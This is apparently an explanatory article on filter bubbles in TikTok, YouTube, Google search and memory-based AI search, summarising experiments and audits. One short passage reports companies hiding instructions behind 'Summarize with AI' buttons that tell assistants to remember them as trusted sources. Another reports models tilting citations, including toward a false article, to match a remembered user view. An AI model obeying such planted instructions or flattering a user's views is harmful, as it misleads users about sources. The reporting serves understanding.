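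The leading hashtags for vaccination and US politics had similar numbers of uses, so popularity alone does not explain the contrast. Pecher and colleagues think TikTok treats subjects prone to misinformation differently. If so, a person could build a good history on vaccination and see no change in their recommendations, because the platform limits the subject for everyone.

Even in the politics feed, the share of videos matching the accounts' interests fell to about 20% near the end of the third and sixth days before recovering. A user who checked only then would have concluded that the history had stopped working, so it is safer to compare several days.

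The researchers also tried balancing the two sides of one subject. In January 2026, four accounts started with 25 left-leaning and 25 right-leaning videos about US politics, and then watched both kinds whenever they appeared. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their feeds began at around −0.7 and drifted to −0.8 over nine days, so a user can't assume that watching both sides equally will produce a balanced feed. The researchers suggest that current events may have made left-leaning videos more popular at the time, and earlier studies that they cite found that TikTok favoured right-leaning videos.

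### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Testing whether narrower recommendations change what people think requires human participants. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans.

The first three used a website built to look like YouTube. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, and a week later came back to watch videos on that subject. After an opening video, the site offered four real YouTube recommendations. Half of the participants got a balanced set, with two videos from each side. The rest got a slanted set, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other. Participants chose a video, then got four more recommendations, and could watch up to five videos in all. They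 then answered the questions again.

Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The liberal share of the videos they chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals, and 12 points lower among conservatives, than with balanced recommendations.

Opinions hardly changed on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Each experiment was large enough to detect an effect of between 0.02 and 0.04, but most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and produced a shift of 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving one step on every five-point question.

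The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations lead people to ever more extreme videos. People watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or did not. Which series they watched made no detectable difference to their opinions. Almost 90% said they had learned something, so videos may add to what people know without changing the side they take.

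Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, which may be too short to show the effect of a slanted feed that a real viewer might watch for years. Liu, Hu and colleagues reply that much shorter exposure can change opinions. The median exposure in comparable *PNAS* experiments from the previous decade was 101 seconds, and some of those experiments found strong effects. In their own study, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, at least when the later recommendations were slanted.

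The reply shows that the experiments could have detected an immediate effect, but the researchers say they cannot rule out small effects that build up over months. They mention a study that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users over time, in which nudges towards more balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. They also cite evidence that YouTube's recommendations quickly stop reflecting a simulated user's extremist history once the user switches to moderate videos, so varied viewing would interrupt a long exposure.

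The treatment was also mild, which is at least as serious a limitation. The slanted and balanced versions differed by one recommendation in four, and people chose at most four videos, so a difference of 12 percentage points comes to about half a video per person. The researchers point out that their slanted version was more one-sided than YouTube's recommendations at the time, so the experiments are a fair test of YouTube as it was. The experiments provide weaker evidence about feeds in which one side has almost disappeared, like those of TikTok's political accounts.

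An experiment on X during the 2024 US election did affect polarisation. In a comment on it published by Science Media Centre Spain, a researcher argues that adjusting the mix of political views in a feed often does little, while reducing hostility towards opponents has a measurable effect. That experiment was also short, and it ran at the most heated point of the campaign among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

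## How to change the query, the clicks or the settings instead

Building a second profile or broadening the first takes weeks, while opening a different result, rewording a query or changing a setting takes seconds. How well these quicker measures work depends on how much of the narrowing comes from the search engine and how much from the user.

### What people click on

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, compared what Google showed people with what they then opened. Around the 2018 and 2020 elections, they surveyed Americans about their politics, and volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results they saw. The final version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2023, covered about 102,000 result pages from 275 people around the 2018 election and 226,000 from 418 people around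 the 2020 election, according to Stening's *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (2023), a Northeastern University news article.

The researchers gave each news site a score from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). They averaged the scores separately for the sites on the first page of results, the sites people visited within a minute of seeing those results, and the news sites people visited by any route. The table, from the 2022 preprint, shows the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

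| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites opened from the results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

None of these gaps is large on a scale two points long. The largest for 2020, 0.134, is the distance between Fox News and the more right-wing Breitbart. But in both years, people's choices differed more than the results Google gave them. Even the small gap in the results may have little to do with profiles. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly different news than independents did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the words in people's queries.

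The design cannot isolate personalisation, because nobody ran the same queries at the same time from a browser with no history. The gap in Google's results combines the effects of query, location and profile, some of which could cancel each other out. The gap for all news sites also reflects visits through bookmarks and social media links, so it is weak evidence of how people use search results.

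The middle row is the most relevant to search, and its 2020 figure is more reliable than its 2018 one. In 2018 the researchers took people's clicks from Google's own activity records, which went back to before the extension was installed, so some clicks and result pages came from different searches. In 2020 the extension recorded both the clicks and the result pages. The scores apply to whole sites, so they don't reflect differences between articles on the same site. The study covered only desktop computers.

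David Lazer, one of the researchers, told Stening that Google could plausibly favour the news sites people visit often, but that "they don't." In the 2020 experiment with simulated voters, Google gave them about half an extra link per page to sites they had visited often, which suggests that Lazer's claim is slightly too strong.

*The search query filter bubble* (Ekström, Madison and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier eye-tracking experiment that supports the finding about clicks. The researchers showed 48 politically committed people simulated Google pages and controlled the political leaning of every link. Participants looked longer at links from their own side and tended to choose them. When the top links came from the other side, participants lost their usual preference for the top of the page.

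A searcher can counteract this by regularly opening a result from an unfamiliar or opposing source. If the strong partisans of 2020 had ignored politics and favoured higher-ranked results, the gap in what they opened would have fallen from 0.096 to about 0.037. The habit also broadens the profile, but it doesn't add results that are missing from the page, and it takes time to read articles the person would otherwise have skipped.

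### What people type

People may also narrow their results by searching in partisan terms. *Searching differently* (2024) argues that people's search terms reflect how they frame an issue. Two research teams tested whether such differences in wording lead to different results, and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020) asked people in California, Ohio and Texas how they would search for a Senate candidate. They kept the answers of 1,045 liberals and conservatives, drew equal numbers from each side, and ran the resulting 1,878 different queries on Google from a browser with no history.

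The study measured similarity with the overlap coefficient, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the size of the smaller set. For the Democratic candidate in California, liberals supplied 170 different queries and conservatives 195, with 29 in common, so the overlap was 29/170, or 0.17. These queries returned 838 and 1,056 different links respectively, with 365 in common, an overlap of 0.44. The averages for all six candidates were almost the same, at 0.17 for queries and 0.45 for links.

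Liberals' and conservatives' results were more alike in their websites than in their links. The number of times each website appeared for liberals correlated with the number for conservatives at 0.985 on average. Only 4% of liberals' results and 6% of conservatives' came from sites that the other side's queries did not return. Trielli and Diakopoulos call this a "mainstreaming effect".

In a Swedish study, Ekström and colleagues gave 54 people six slanted queries on each of eight topics and asked which one they would normally use. On immigration, the choices ranged from "immigration a gain" to "immigration repatriation". On every topic except Islam, people tended to pick queries that matched their own politics. Political leaning, together with age and sex, explained 12–39% of the variation in their choices.

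The team then ran all 48 queries on Google and printed the top six results for each. Fifteen other people put the six printouts on each topic in order from left-wing to right-wing. The leaning of the queries correlated with the order of the printouts at 0.60, so the query explained about 36% of the variation in the results. Ekström and colleagues concluded that people may create their own filter bubbles, even without personalisation.

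Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of queries. In Trielli and Diakopoulos's sample, 54% of the queries contained only the candidate's name or a description of the election, and most of the others asked about matters such as the candidate's background or positions. Liberals and conservatives were curious about different things, but few of their queries assumed an answer. Ekström and colleagues chose slanted phrases after finding that most popular searches on their topics were neutral. At least two of their participants said they might not have used any of the phrases offered.

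The teams also measured different things. Trielli and Diakopoulos compared websites, which can miss differences in content, since one newspaper can supply an article for a policy to one group and one against it to the other. Ekström's raters judged the content itself, but they had to rank the six pages from left to right, even if all six were nearly the same. Their ranking therefore shows that slanted queries shift the results, but not by how much.

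The two findings are compatible if people get much the same sources from neutral queries but not from slanted ones. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found this pattern on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Partisan queries returned more ideological results, while neutral ones tended to bridge the divide. But results for right-leaning queries shifted towards left-leaning sources on all three engines. Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, cite a study of the 2021 German election in which the sources varied substantially with the party named in the query.

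How much this matters depends on how often people write slanted queries. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people to write a Google query on each of six subjects. The share of queries that leaned one way ranged from 9% for future crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The direction of the queries correlated only weakly with people's existing beliefs (0.13 to 0.24).

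Few people slant their queries deliberately. When 713 people wrote a query about the health effects of a food or drink they chose, only 8% said they had wanted to confirm what they already believed. Rewording therefore helps with only a minority of searches, though the people making them may not notice that they need it.

### One question in three wordings

Leung and Urminsky also tested whether wording the same search differently affects what people believe. They randomly assigned each participant one of three queries about caffeine to run on Google, then asked them to rate its health effects from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive).

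| Wording | Query | Average belief after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | "caffeine health benefits" | 5.06 |
| Broad | "caffeine health benefits and risks" | 4.43 |
| Opposed | "caffeine health risks" | 3.51 |

Because the assignment was random, the three groups should have had similar beliefs beforehand. To check whether the wording alone could have influenced people, the researchers showed another 251 people the same broad results under all three queries. Beliefs did not differ between the queries, so the results must have made the difference. In a later experiment with 346 students, 52% of those who had searched for benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

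Running both one-sided queries gives more material than running the broad one. Suppose each one-sided query returns ten results for its own side, while the broad query returns five for each side. Each one-sided page then has an entropy of 0 over the two sides, and the broad page has an entropy of 1. The two one-sided pages combined also have an entropy of 1, but they contain 20 results instead of 10, and many of them will argue one case in detail. The broad query is quicker, and its results are more likely to weigh the two sides against each other.

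A reader who favours nuclear energy can find opposing articles immediately by searching for "nuclear energy is bad", but reading such articles for weeks may not change the order of the results.

People seldom do this unprompted. Leung and Urminsky had half of 130 people run a second caffeine search in their own words. Their final beliefs were no less tied to their original beliefs than those of people who had searched once. Asking people beforehand to imagine what the opposite query would have led them to believe helped more. It roughly halved the difference in belief between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87. Running the opposite query is a surer method than imagining it.

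People keep most of their prior opinion even after searching with a broad query. In a test with 751 people, two people whose beliefs differed by one point before the search differed afterwards by 0.64 of a point on average if they used their own queries, and by 0.55 if they both used the broad one. The researchers expect weaker effects on polarised political subjects, where people resist changing their minds. They measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. On a subject with much misinformation, a broader query can bring up false claims that a narrow one would miss.

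Rewording a query removes the narrowing that comes from the user's own assumptions, but it takes a few seconds and gives the user a second page to read. It doesn't change the profile. It also produces little serendipity, because people can only type the opposite of something they have already thought of. For example, someone who searches for "caffeine health risks" already suspects that caffeine has health risks.

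### Letting the search engine broaden the results

A search engine could add the missing results itself. Leung and Urminsky built one that alternated Google's results for the user's query with those for "caffeine health risks and benefits". The 193 participants thought they were testing a new search engine. Those who got the mixture ended up with more positive beliefs about caffeine than those who got only the results for their own query (4.72 against 4.22), and the two groups found their results about equally relevant and useful. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button, although they might not use it in practice.

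In *Promoting Civil Discourse Through Search Engine Diversity*, Yom-Tov, Dumais and Guo (2014) had already tried inserting opposing views into real search results. They first analysed data from a search engine, which Ekström and colleagues identify as Bing, and combined users' locations with voting records by zip code. People were more likely to read news that agreed with their own side's politics, but were more willing to read an article from an opposing site if its language resembled that of their own side.

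The researchers used this to choose which opposing pages to show. They compared language models (here, statistical descriptions of the words a text or a group of people uses) and picked pages whose wording was close to the reader's. Opposing pages with above-average similarity got 38% more clicks than those with below-average similarity. Over the longer term, people who saw more diverse results went on to read more diverse results and became more interested in news overall.

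The 38% increase is relative. If readers clicked on 5% of the less similar pages, they would have clicked on about 7% of the more similar ones, so most of the opposing pages could still have gone unread. Choosing pages by familiar wording may also favour moderate articles over those that make the other side's strongest case. The continued reading is more encouraging, because it suggests that the habit can last beyond the page that started it. But the experiment measured reading, so it doesn't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

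This kind of broadening requires no effort from users, but they cannot switch it on themselves, and the search engine selects which opposing pages to add. Users can still do something similar by looking for opponents who write in familiar terms. A reader who values free markets, for instance, might be more open to a market-based argument for a carbon tax than to an anti-capitalist one.

### Turning personalisation off and deleting the history

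One of Google's two newer settings lets users tell Google not to use their history to personalise recommendations, and the other lets them stop it from saving new history. Switching off either one does not delete the existing record, so someone who wants neither the record nor its effects has to switch off both and delete the saved activity.

Even then, Google still uses context such as location and recent searches. Account settings may not cover signed-out searches, so a person who often searches while signed out should also clear the browser's cookies.

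Removing a person's history would probably help little, since removing one as influential as the simulated voters' would free only about half a place on the results page. The replacement, a baseline result, could come from an equally familiar newspaper. The person's own queries and clicks would still narrow what they read.

Without personalisation, ambiguous queries are somewhat less convenient, because the user may have to add a word. Deleting the history also removes the user's list of past searches and visited results. Switching off personalised recommendations is reversible, so it makes sense to try that first and to delete the history only if the results still differ from those of a history-free browser by more than chance.

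### The option that EU law requires

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. The Act counts the ranking of search results as a recommender system. The European Commission designated Google Search and Bing as very large search engines in April 2023.

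Under the Act, as in EU data protection law, profiling means using software to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour, from their personal data. An option without profiling should therefore remove the effect of an inferred interest in cycling or conservative politics, but it need not make the results more varied. A system that showed everyone the ten most popular pages would comply, even if its users saw a narrower range than before. The Act also does not require companies to make the option the default, so people have to find it and switch it on.

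For web search, the option can achieve little more than switching off personalisation does. It matters more for a video feed, where the ranking depends heavily on the viewer's history. But the user also loses more there, because the recommendations that matched their tastes go along with the ones that narrowed them.

### Using another search engine

Switching to another search engine leaves the old profile behind and also changes the ranking method, the index of pages or both. It is therefore a stronger measure than any of Google's settings, as the tiny overlap between Google's and DuckDuckGo's results in the Dublin experiment suggests.

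Pairing Google with Bing or DuckDuckGo should give a user a wider range of sources than pairing Bing with DuckDuckGo. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* found that Bing and DuckDuckGo resembled each other more than either resembled Google. They were also more likely than Google to return stories told through conflict or individual people's experiences. The accuracy of the sources was similar on all three.

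Search engines have their own political leanings. The same study found that Google had the most politically neutral sources, while Bing and DuckDuckGo were more likely to return right-leaning ones. Makhortykh and colleagues found that both Google and Bing tended to favour left-leaning media before the 2024 US election. The two studies used different queries, so their findings do not directly contradict each other. But users cannot reliably choose an engine for its politics from these findings, so comparing two engines is safer than replacing one with the other.

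Using a second search engine does not change the user's wording or location. It adds about a minute to each search, and some of the new results will be worse.

### Preferred Sources

Google also lets users personalise their results deliberately through a setting called Preferred Sources, which it introduced in the United States and India in August 2025. Users name the news outlets they like, and Google shows those outlets more often in the "Top Stories" box when they have published something recent and relevant.

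Southern (2026) objects in *Preferred Sources & AI Mode Are Creating Filter Bubbles* that such loyalty tools reward publishers that readers already trust. Readers have to know a site before they can prefer it, and a new or little-known site is harder to get to know if better-known outlets take up the space. Southern makes the same complaint about AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature.

The objection is reasonable about discovery. A user who selects three newspapers they already read gives up places in the results that might have gone to a paper they had never heard of. But "filter bubble" is a doubtful name for this, because users choose the outlets themselves and can remove them.

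The setting can also work in the opposite direction. Someone who normally reads left-leaning papers could select two or three good right-leaning ones, or a local paper from another region, and Google would show those papers more often without needing weeks of visits first. This would reduce the advantage familiar sites have in "Top Stories", but it would not affect ordinary links, and the person would still have to open the articles. It would also be a poor source of surprises, because users have to know an outlet's name to select it.

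## How to check AI search that remembers its user

An ordinary search engine returns a list of links for the user to choose from. AI search makes more of the choices itself. It turns a question into several searches, reads some of the pages they return, and writes one answer that cites a few of them. Google's AI Mode works this way, using what SiliconANGLE (2026) calls a "fan-out query mechanism".

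A user's profile can affect what an AI search system searches for, which sources it chooses and how it words the answer. Suppose someone asks what to do on a weekend in Chicago, and the system knows that they have small children. It might search for children's museums, cite a parenting site instead of a jazz magazine, and say more about ice cream than about architecture.

The user has little chance of noticing what is missing. Google's first page usually has nine or ten links, but a GPT model with web search cited a median of three sources when Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested it. Their paper, *Answer Bubbles*, also mentions a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits. Opening an unfamiliar link can offset narrow results in ordinary search, but these figures suggest it helps less in AI search.

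### What Google's Personal Intelligence draws on

Personal Intelligence lets Google's AI use information from a person's other Google apps. The feature came to AI Mode in January 2026, at first only for paying subscribers in the United States, who could connect Gmail and Google Photos. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* describes the connection as strictly opt-in. In its example, AI Mode plans a family trip using a hotel booking in Gmail and old holiday photographs.

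The same post presents the feature as a source of discoveries. Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, was looking for trainers, and AI Mode suggested a new style from a brand he had just bought from. He hadn't seen the style before and bought a pair immediately. The suggestion was useful but very similar to his last purchase. Google also warns that the system may connect unrelated topics by mistake.

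Google has since widened the feature several times. In March it opened AI Mode's version to people in the US without a subscription, but only for personal accounts (Google, *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026). In May it announced that it was extending this version to nearly 200 countries and territories and 98 languages (Google, *100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, 2026). TechCabal noted that another Google page still listed the feature as available only in the US (*Everything announced at the Google I/O 2026*, 2026). Android Authority reported that the version in the separate Gemini app left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK when it went worldwide. Users outside the US should therefore check their own settings.

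Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) reports that Google connected Google Wallet to AI Mode on 23 November, letting it read a user's spending, and said that Google Drive and the Gemini app would follow within weeks. The connections are under "Connected Apps" in the Search Personalization settings. Google promised an icon below each tailored answer that shows what context AI Mode used. Users can correct that context in the conversation, for example by saying that they are no longer vegetarian.

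The same announcement included a less prominent change that matters more for testing. AI Mode and AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results, will take more account of recent searches, so that someone planning a trip can continue in a new thread. A new conversation therefore no longer guarantees results unaffected by earlier searches, even for people who haven't connected anything.

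Users may also have switched on more than they remember. In November, Google was showing pop-ups that urged people to turn on Personal Intelligence (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence*). A control that Google announced on 30 November could add to the confusion. It lets people keep their search history while refusing its use in training AI models (Google, 2026, *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*), but it doesn't stop Google from personalising answers.

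### What other assistants remember

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined memories that ChatGPT had stored about its users and found that ChatGPT had added 96% of them without being asked. The study covered 2,050 memories from 80 people, and 28% contained information that EU privacy law classes as sensitive, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026).

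These memories can be out of date. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a journalist who asked ChatGPT to draw her from memory and got a picture with a wedding ring, although she was no longer married. Memories can also come from someone other than the user. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, some of which told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

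A user's old remark may affect a chatbot's answer on another subject. Josh Joseph, a scientist quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026), imagines someone who mentions money worries and weeks later asks for career advice. The chatbot recommends better-paid jobs over more suitable ones, and the person never learns why.

Some designs make the use of memory easier to detect. Anthropic's Claude looked up past conversations through searches that the user could see, according to the software developer Simon Willison, who had complained about ChatGPT's memory. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Google's Gemini app uses its Personal Intelligence feature only when the model determines that it will help. A test with one question may therefore find no effect because the model did not use the memory that time.

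### How to run the test

The test is the same as for ordinary search, except that it compares memory states instead of profiles and uses repeated answers instead of a control pair. Repetition matters more here because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, even when nothing about the user has changed.

1. Read the stored memories and the list of connected apps, and note anything relevant to the question.
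2. Prepare at least two states: the usual memory, and an empty one in a new account with no history or connected apps. A new account is safer than deletion, because CJR reports a 2025 test in which assistants sometimes brought back memories the user had deleted.
3. Add a third state with one irrelevant memory, such as a fact about a houseplant. This shows whether having any memory at all changes the answers.
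4. Choose a question that many sources could answer, and ask it word for word in a new conversation each time. Alternate between the states, so that a change in the news affects them all.
5. Save the whole answer and its sources in order, along with any searches the assistant shows.
6. After each run, check whether the assistant has stored the question itself as a new interest, because the "empty" state may no longer be empty.
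7. Compare answers from different states, then answers from the same state, and subtract the second difference from the first, as with a control pair.

Ten answers per memory state can reveal only large effects. For example, a newspaper might appear in three of ten answers with the empty memory and seven of ten with the usual one. If memory had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. With 20 answers per state and the same proportions, that probability falls to about 3%.

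The answers' sources are easier to compare than their wording. To compare the wording, the tester can remove anything that shows which state each answer came from, shuffle the answers, and ask someone else to sort them by viewpoint.

### One remembered sentence and the 2026 midterms

In April 2026, CJR wrote that no study had directly tested how personalisation features affect an assistant's choice of news sources. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, ran such a test in early October, using five questions about the US midterm elections, including one about whether fraud was likely to play a role.

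Hagar's software gave each model a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from the centre and three from the right, and the tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. The models could open any of the articles before writing an answer with citations.

Just before the question, the software inserted one short memory, such as "The user identifies as a Republican", with no instructions about how to use it. Hagar used nine memories, including the one about the houseplant, and a control with none. The test covered three OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5). Ten repetitions of every combination produced 3,000 answers. Each answer with a memory had a matching answer without one, from the same model and with the articles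 in the same order.

The main measure of political leaning was the balance of the first three citations:

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / articles counted

It runs from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right). The table shows the average change across the six models.

| Memory | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Answers with that publisher in the first three citations | +33 points |
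| Likes a centrist publisher | The same | +33 points |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | The same | +39 points |
| Is a Republican | Balance | +0.125 |
| Is a Democrat | Balance | −0.035 (could be chance) |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Balance | +0.123 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Answers citing the false or conspiratorial article | +6.3 points |

The houseplant had no detectable effect. Memories that the user was a professor (an occupation that leans Democratic) or a real estate broker (one that leans Republican) had none either. The test therefore provides no evidence that the models inferred people's politics from their jobs.

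A shift of 0.125 is equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The effect was largest for GPT-6.1 Sol, at 0.24. The Republican memory had a statistically significant effect on only two individual models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

The shift could make the sources more balanced. With no memory, all six models leaned left, from −0.10 for Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The Republican memory moved GPT-6.1 Sol to about −0.12, so its sources were more balanced with that memory than with none. The audit thus supports the filter bubble claim that results follow people's views, but not the claim that each person sees a narrower range.

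Naming a favourite publisher mostly moved it up the list in the Claude models' answers, because they cited about seven of the ten articles anyway. The OpenAI models cited about three, so naming a favourite often added a publisher they would otherwise have left out. For GPT-6 Astra, the right-leaning favourite appeared among the first three citations in 78% of answers, up from 24%. One sentence naming a favourite therefore changed about half a citation, on average, among the first three, while months of browsing changed about half a link on a full page of Google results for the simulated voters of 2020.

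That comparison exaggerates the difference between AI and ordinary search, because a browsing history is only indirect evidence of a preference. Telling a model that a user likes a newspaper is more like the user choosing that newspaper in Google's Preferred Sources setting.

The result on misinformation is the least general. Most of the effect came from Opus 5.5, which cited the false or conspiratorial articles in 54% of answers with the distrust memory and 24% without. The three OpenAI models never cited them. A model may also cite an article to warn against it or rebut it, as Hagar acknowledges. In the distrust memory, the user was also developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. A model might reasonably show such a user the claims in circulation, so distrust of the media alone might have had a smaller effect.

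Hagar built the test around open software rather than the companies' own products, which may handle memory differently. Real memories are also longer and messier than one sentence placed just before the question, so each item might have less effect. But because the articles were fixed, memory could not affect the searches. In a live product, a model that remembers its user is Republican might also search in different words, which could increase the effect.

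### What this means for separate or emptier memories

An assistant's memory is much quicker to change than a search profile. If commercial products behave like the models in the audit, a user could set up a second point of view in a minute by telling another account to remember that they prefer different publishers. If the model cites only three sources, the second answer could include several that the first left out.

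However, the user would have to name those publishers, so this works better for finding the views of opponents they already know than for finding unexpected ones. Asking for sources from both sides in the question might work as well, but the audit did not test that. The second account also has to be compared with asking the same question twice in the first, since two answers that draw on the same memory may also cite different sources.

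Separate conversations within one account are a poor substitute for separate accounts. Google plans to let AI Mode and the Gemini app share context, so an interest from one may turn up in the other.

Clearing the memory removes the tilt that comes from the user's remembered views but not the model's own, so it doesn't guarantee a neutral answer. All six models leaned left without any memory, even with equal numbers of articles from the left and the right.

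It is not known whether a broadened memory works. A person could tell the assistant to remember that they read both left- and right-leaning papers, but the model might cite both, cite only one or ignore the instruction. Hagar leaves longer and contradictory memories for future work. In the meantime, the simplest check is to ask the question once with the usual memory and once with an empty one, which only means reading a second answer.

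### Different answers without any memory

Two large studies show how AI search without memory affects the range of sources and topics. Neither tested memory, so their results cannot show the effect of a profile.

Huang and colleagues sent 11,000 real queries, divided equally among 11 subjects, to five systems: a small GPT model with and without web search, Perplexity's search with a Grok model, Google's AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results. The researchers then compared the 100 websites each system cited most often.

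The lists for AI Overviews and ordinary Google results shared about 81 websites, a Jaccard index of 0.68. The list for the GPT model with search shared only about 40 with ordinary Google, an index of 0.25. The GPT model took 27% of its citations from encyclopaedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% for each Google system. It took almost none from social media, while Google's ordinary results took 13% from social media and forums.

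The researchers call these differences "answer bubbles". They depend on which system a person uses and would be the same for everyone who uses it, so they are not filter bubbles. They suggest that adding a second AI system, like adding a second search engine, should bring up many websites that the first rarely cites.

The study also found far fewer hedging words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", in answers based on a web search. Compared with the GPT model without search, hedging was 40% lower in the version with search and 60% lower in AI Overviews. The study reports that these answers keep their confident language, but its table shows that words expressing certainty also fell, by about 30% and 50%. AI Overviews also run on a different model, so some of their difference may have nothing to do with searching.

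### The Washington Post experiment

The other study, *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), followed 37,561 people who searched the *Washington Post*'s website in October and early November 2024. The newspaper assigned each person to one of two groups. Both searched the same archive and saw ordinary results, but one group also saw an AI answer above the results, which cited up to five articles.

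The researchers sorted the archive into 58 topics and measured how widely each person's reading was spread, using the effective number of topics, which is calculated from entropy. Someone who reads equally about four topics scores 4, and someone who reads about the same four but mostly about one scores less. The average was 4.58 with ordinary search and 5.55 with AI answers. The ten most popular topics made up 36.7% of what people in the AI group read, compared with 40.7% in the ordinary search group.

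The researchers also found that people in the AI group had more in common, consuming 69% more per person on the 14 topics that reached the most readers.

Reading could become both more spread out and more shared because the total amount also grew. The table gives the averages per person. Each article or AI answer counts as 1, which the researchers divide among its topics.

| | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
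|---|---|---|
| On the 14 widely read topics | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| On the other 44 topics | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Total | 1.36 | 2.48 |
| Share on the 14 topics | 50% | 46% |

People got more of the common topics in absolute terms, and still more of the rest.

The researchers counted an AI answer as consumed once it appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it. They also averaged the topics of the articles each answer cited, so one answer citing five articles could cover more topics than any single article. When they counted only the articles people opened, the spread of topics for individual readers did not differ significantly between the groups. The share of people who opened an article mainly about a widely read topic was slightly lower in the AI group (35.1%, compared with 36.9%). The broader range therefore depends mostly on people reading the answers.

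### Why conversational search can still narrow a viewpoint

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 115 Americans to research a disputed question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a system based on GPT-4, with or without references. The system could use the current conversation but had no information about the person from earlier ones. All versions used the same 47 documents per topic, split almost evenly for and against.

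The researchers classed each query as agreeing with the person's existing view, disagreeing with it, or neutral. On the ordinary search page, the share of agreeing queries was only 1.5 percentage points higher than the share of disagreeing ones. In the two conversational versions, it was 15 and 16 points higher. People made about three and a half queries each, so the gap in the conversational versions was roughly half a query per person.

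People's stated opinions did not change measurably, and the essays were equally slanted in all three groups. The balanced documents may have compensated for the slanted questions. But when people then read two new articles, one on each side, those who had used conversational search more strongly favoured the one they agreed with. Their agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 after ordinary search.

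In a later field experiment, reported in *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), people spent eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google without its AI summaries. The ChatGPT group explored less of the subject and learned less on average. The researchers suggest that talking to a chatbot leads people to ask narrower questions.

These results are compatible with those from the *Washington Post*, because that experiment measured topics and Sharma's measured viewpoints. An answer to a question about the benefits of universal health care might mention hospitals, taxes and elections, which would count as three topics even if every source favoured the policy. The *Post*'s readers also used a normal search box with an answer added above the results, while Sharma's participants held a conversation, which may have led them to express their opinions. AI answers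 can also give everyone on one website more in common even if people who use different AI systems get different sources.

If an assistant stores the slant of a person's questions and chooses sources to match, its answers may lead the person to ask more slanted questions. In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues gave the system opinions, and people's queries became more slanted when those opinions matched their own. The researchers set the opinions, so it is still unknown whether a memory built up over months of ordinary use would have the same effect.
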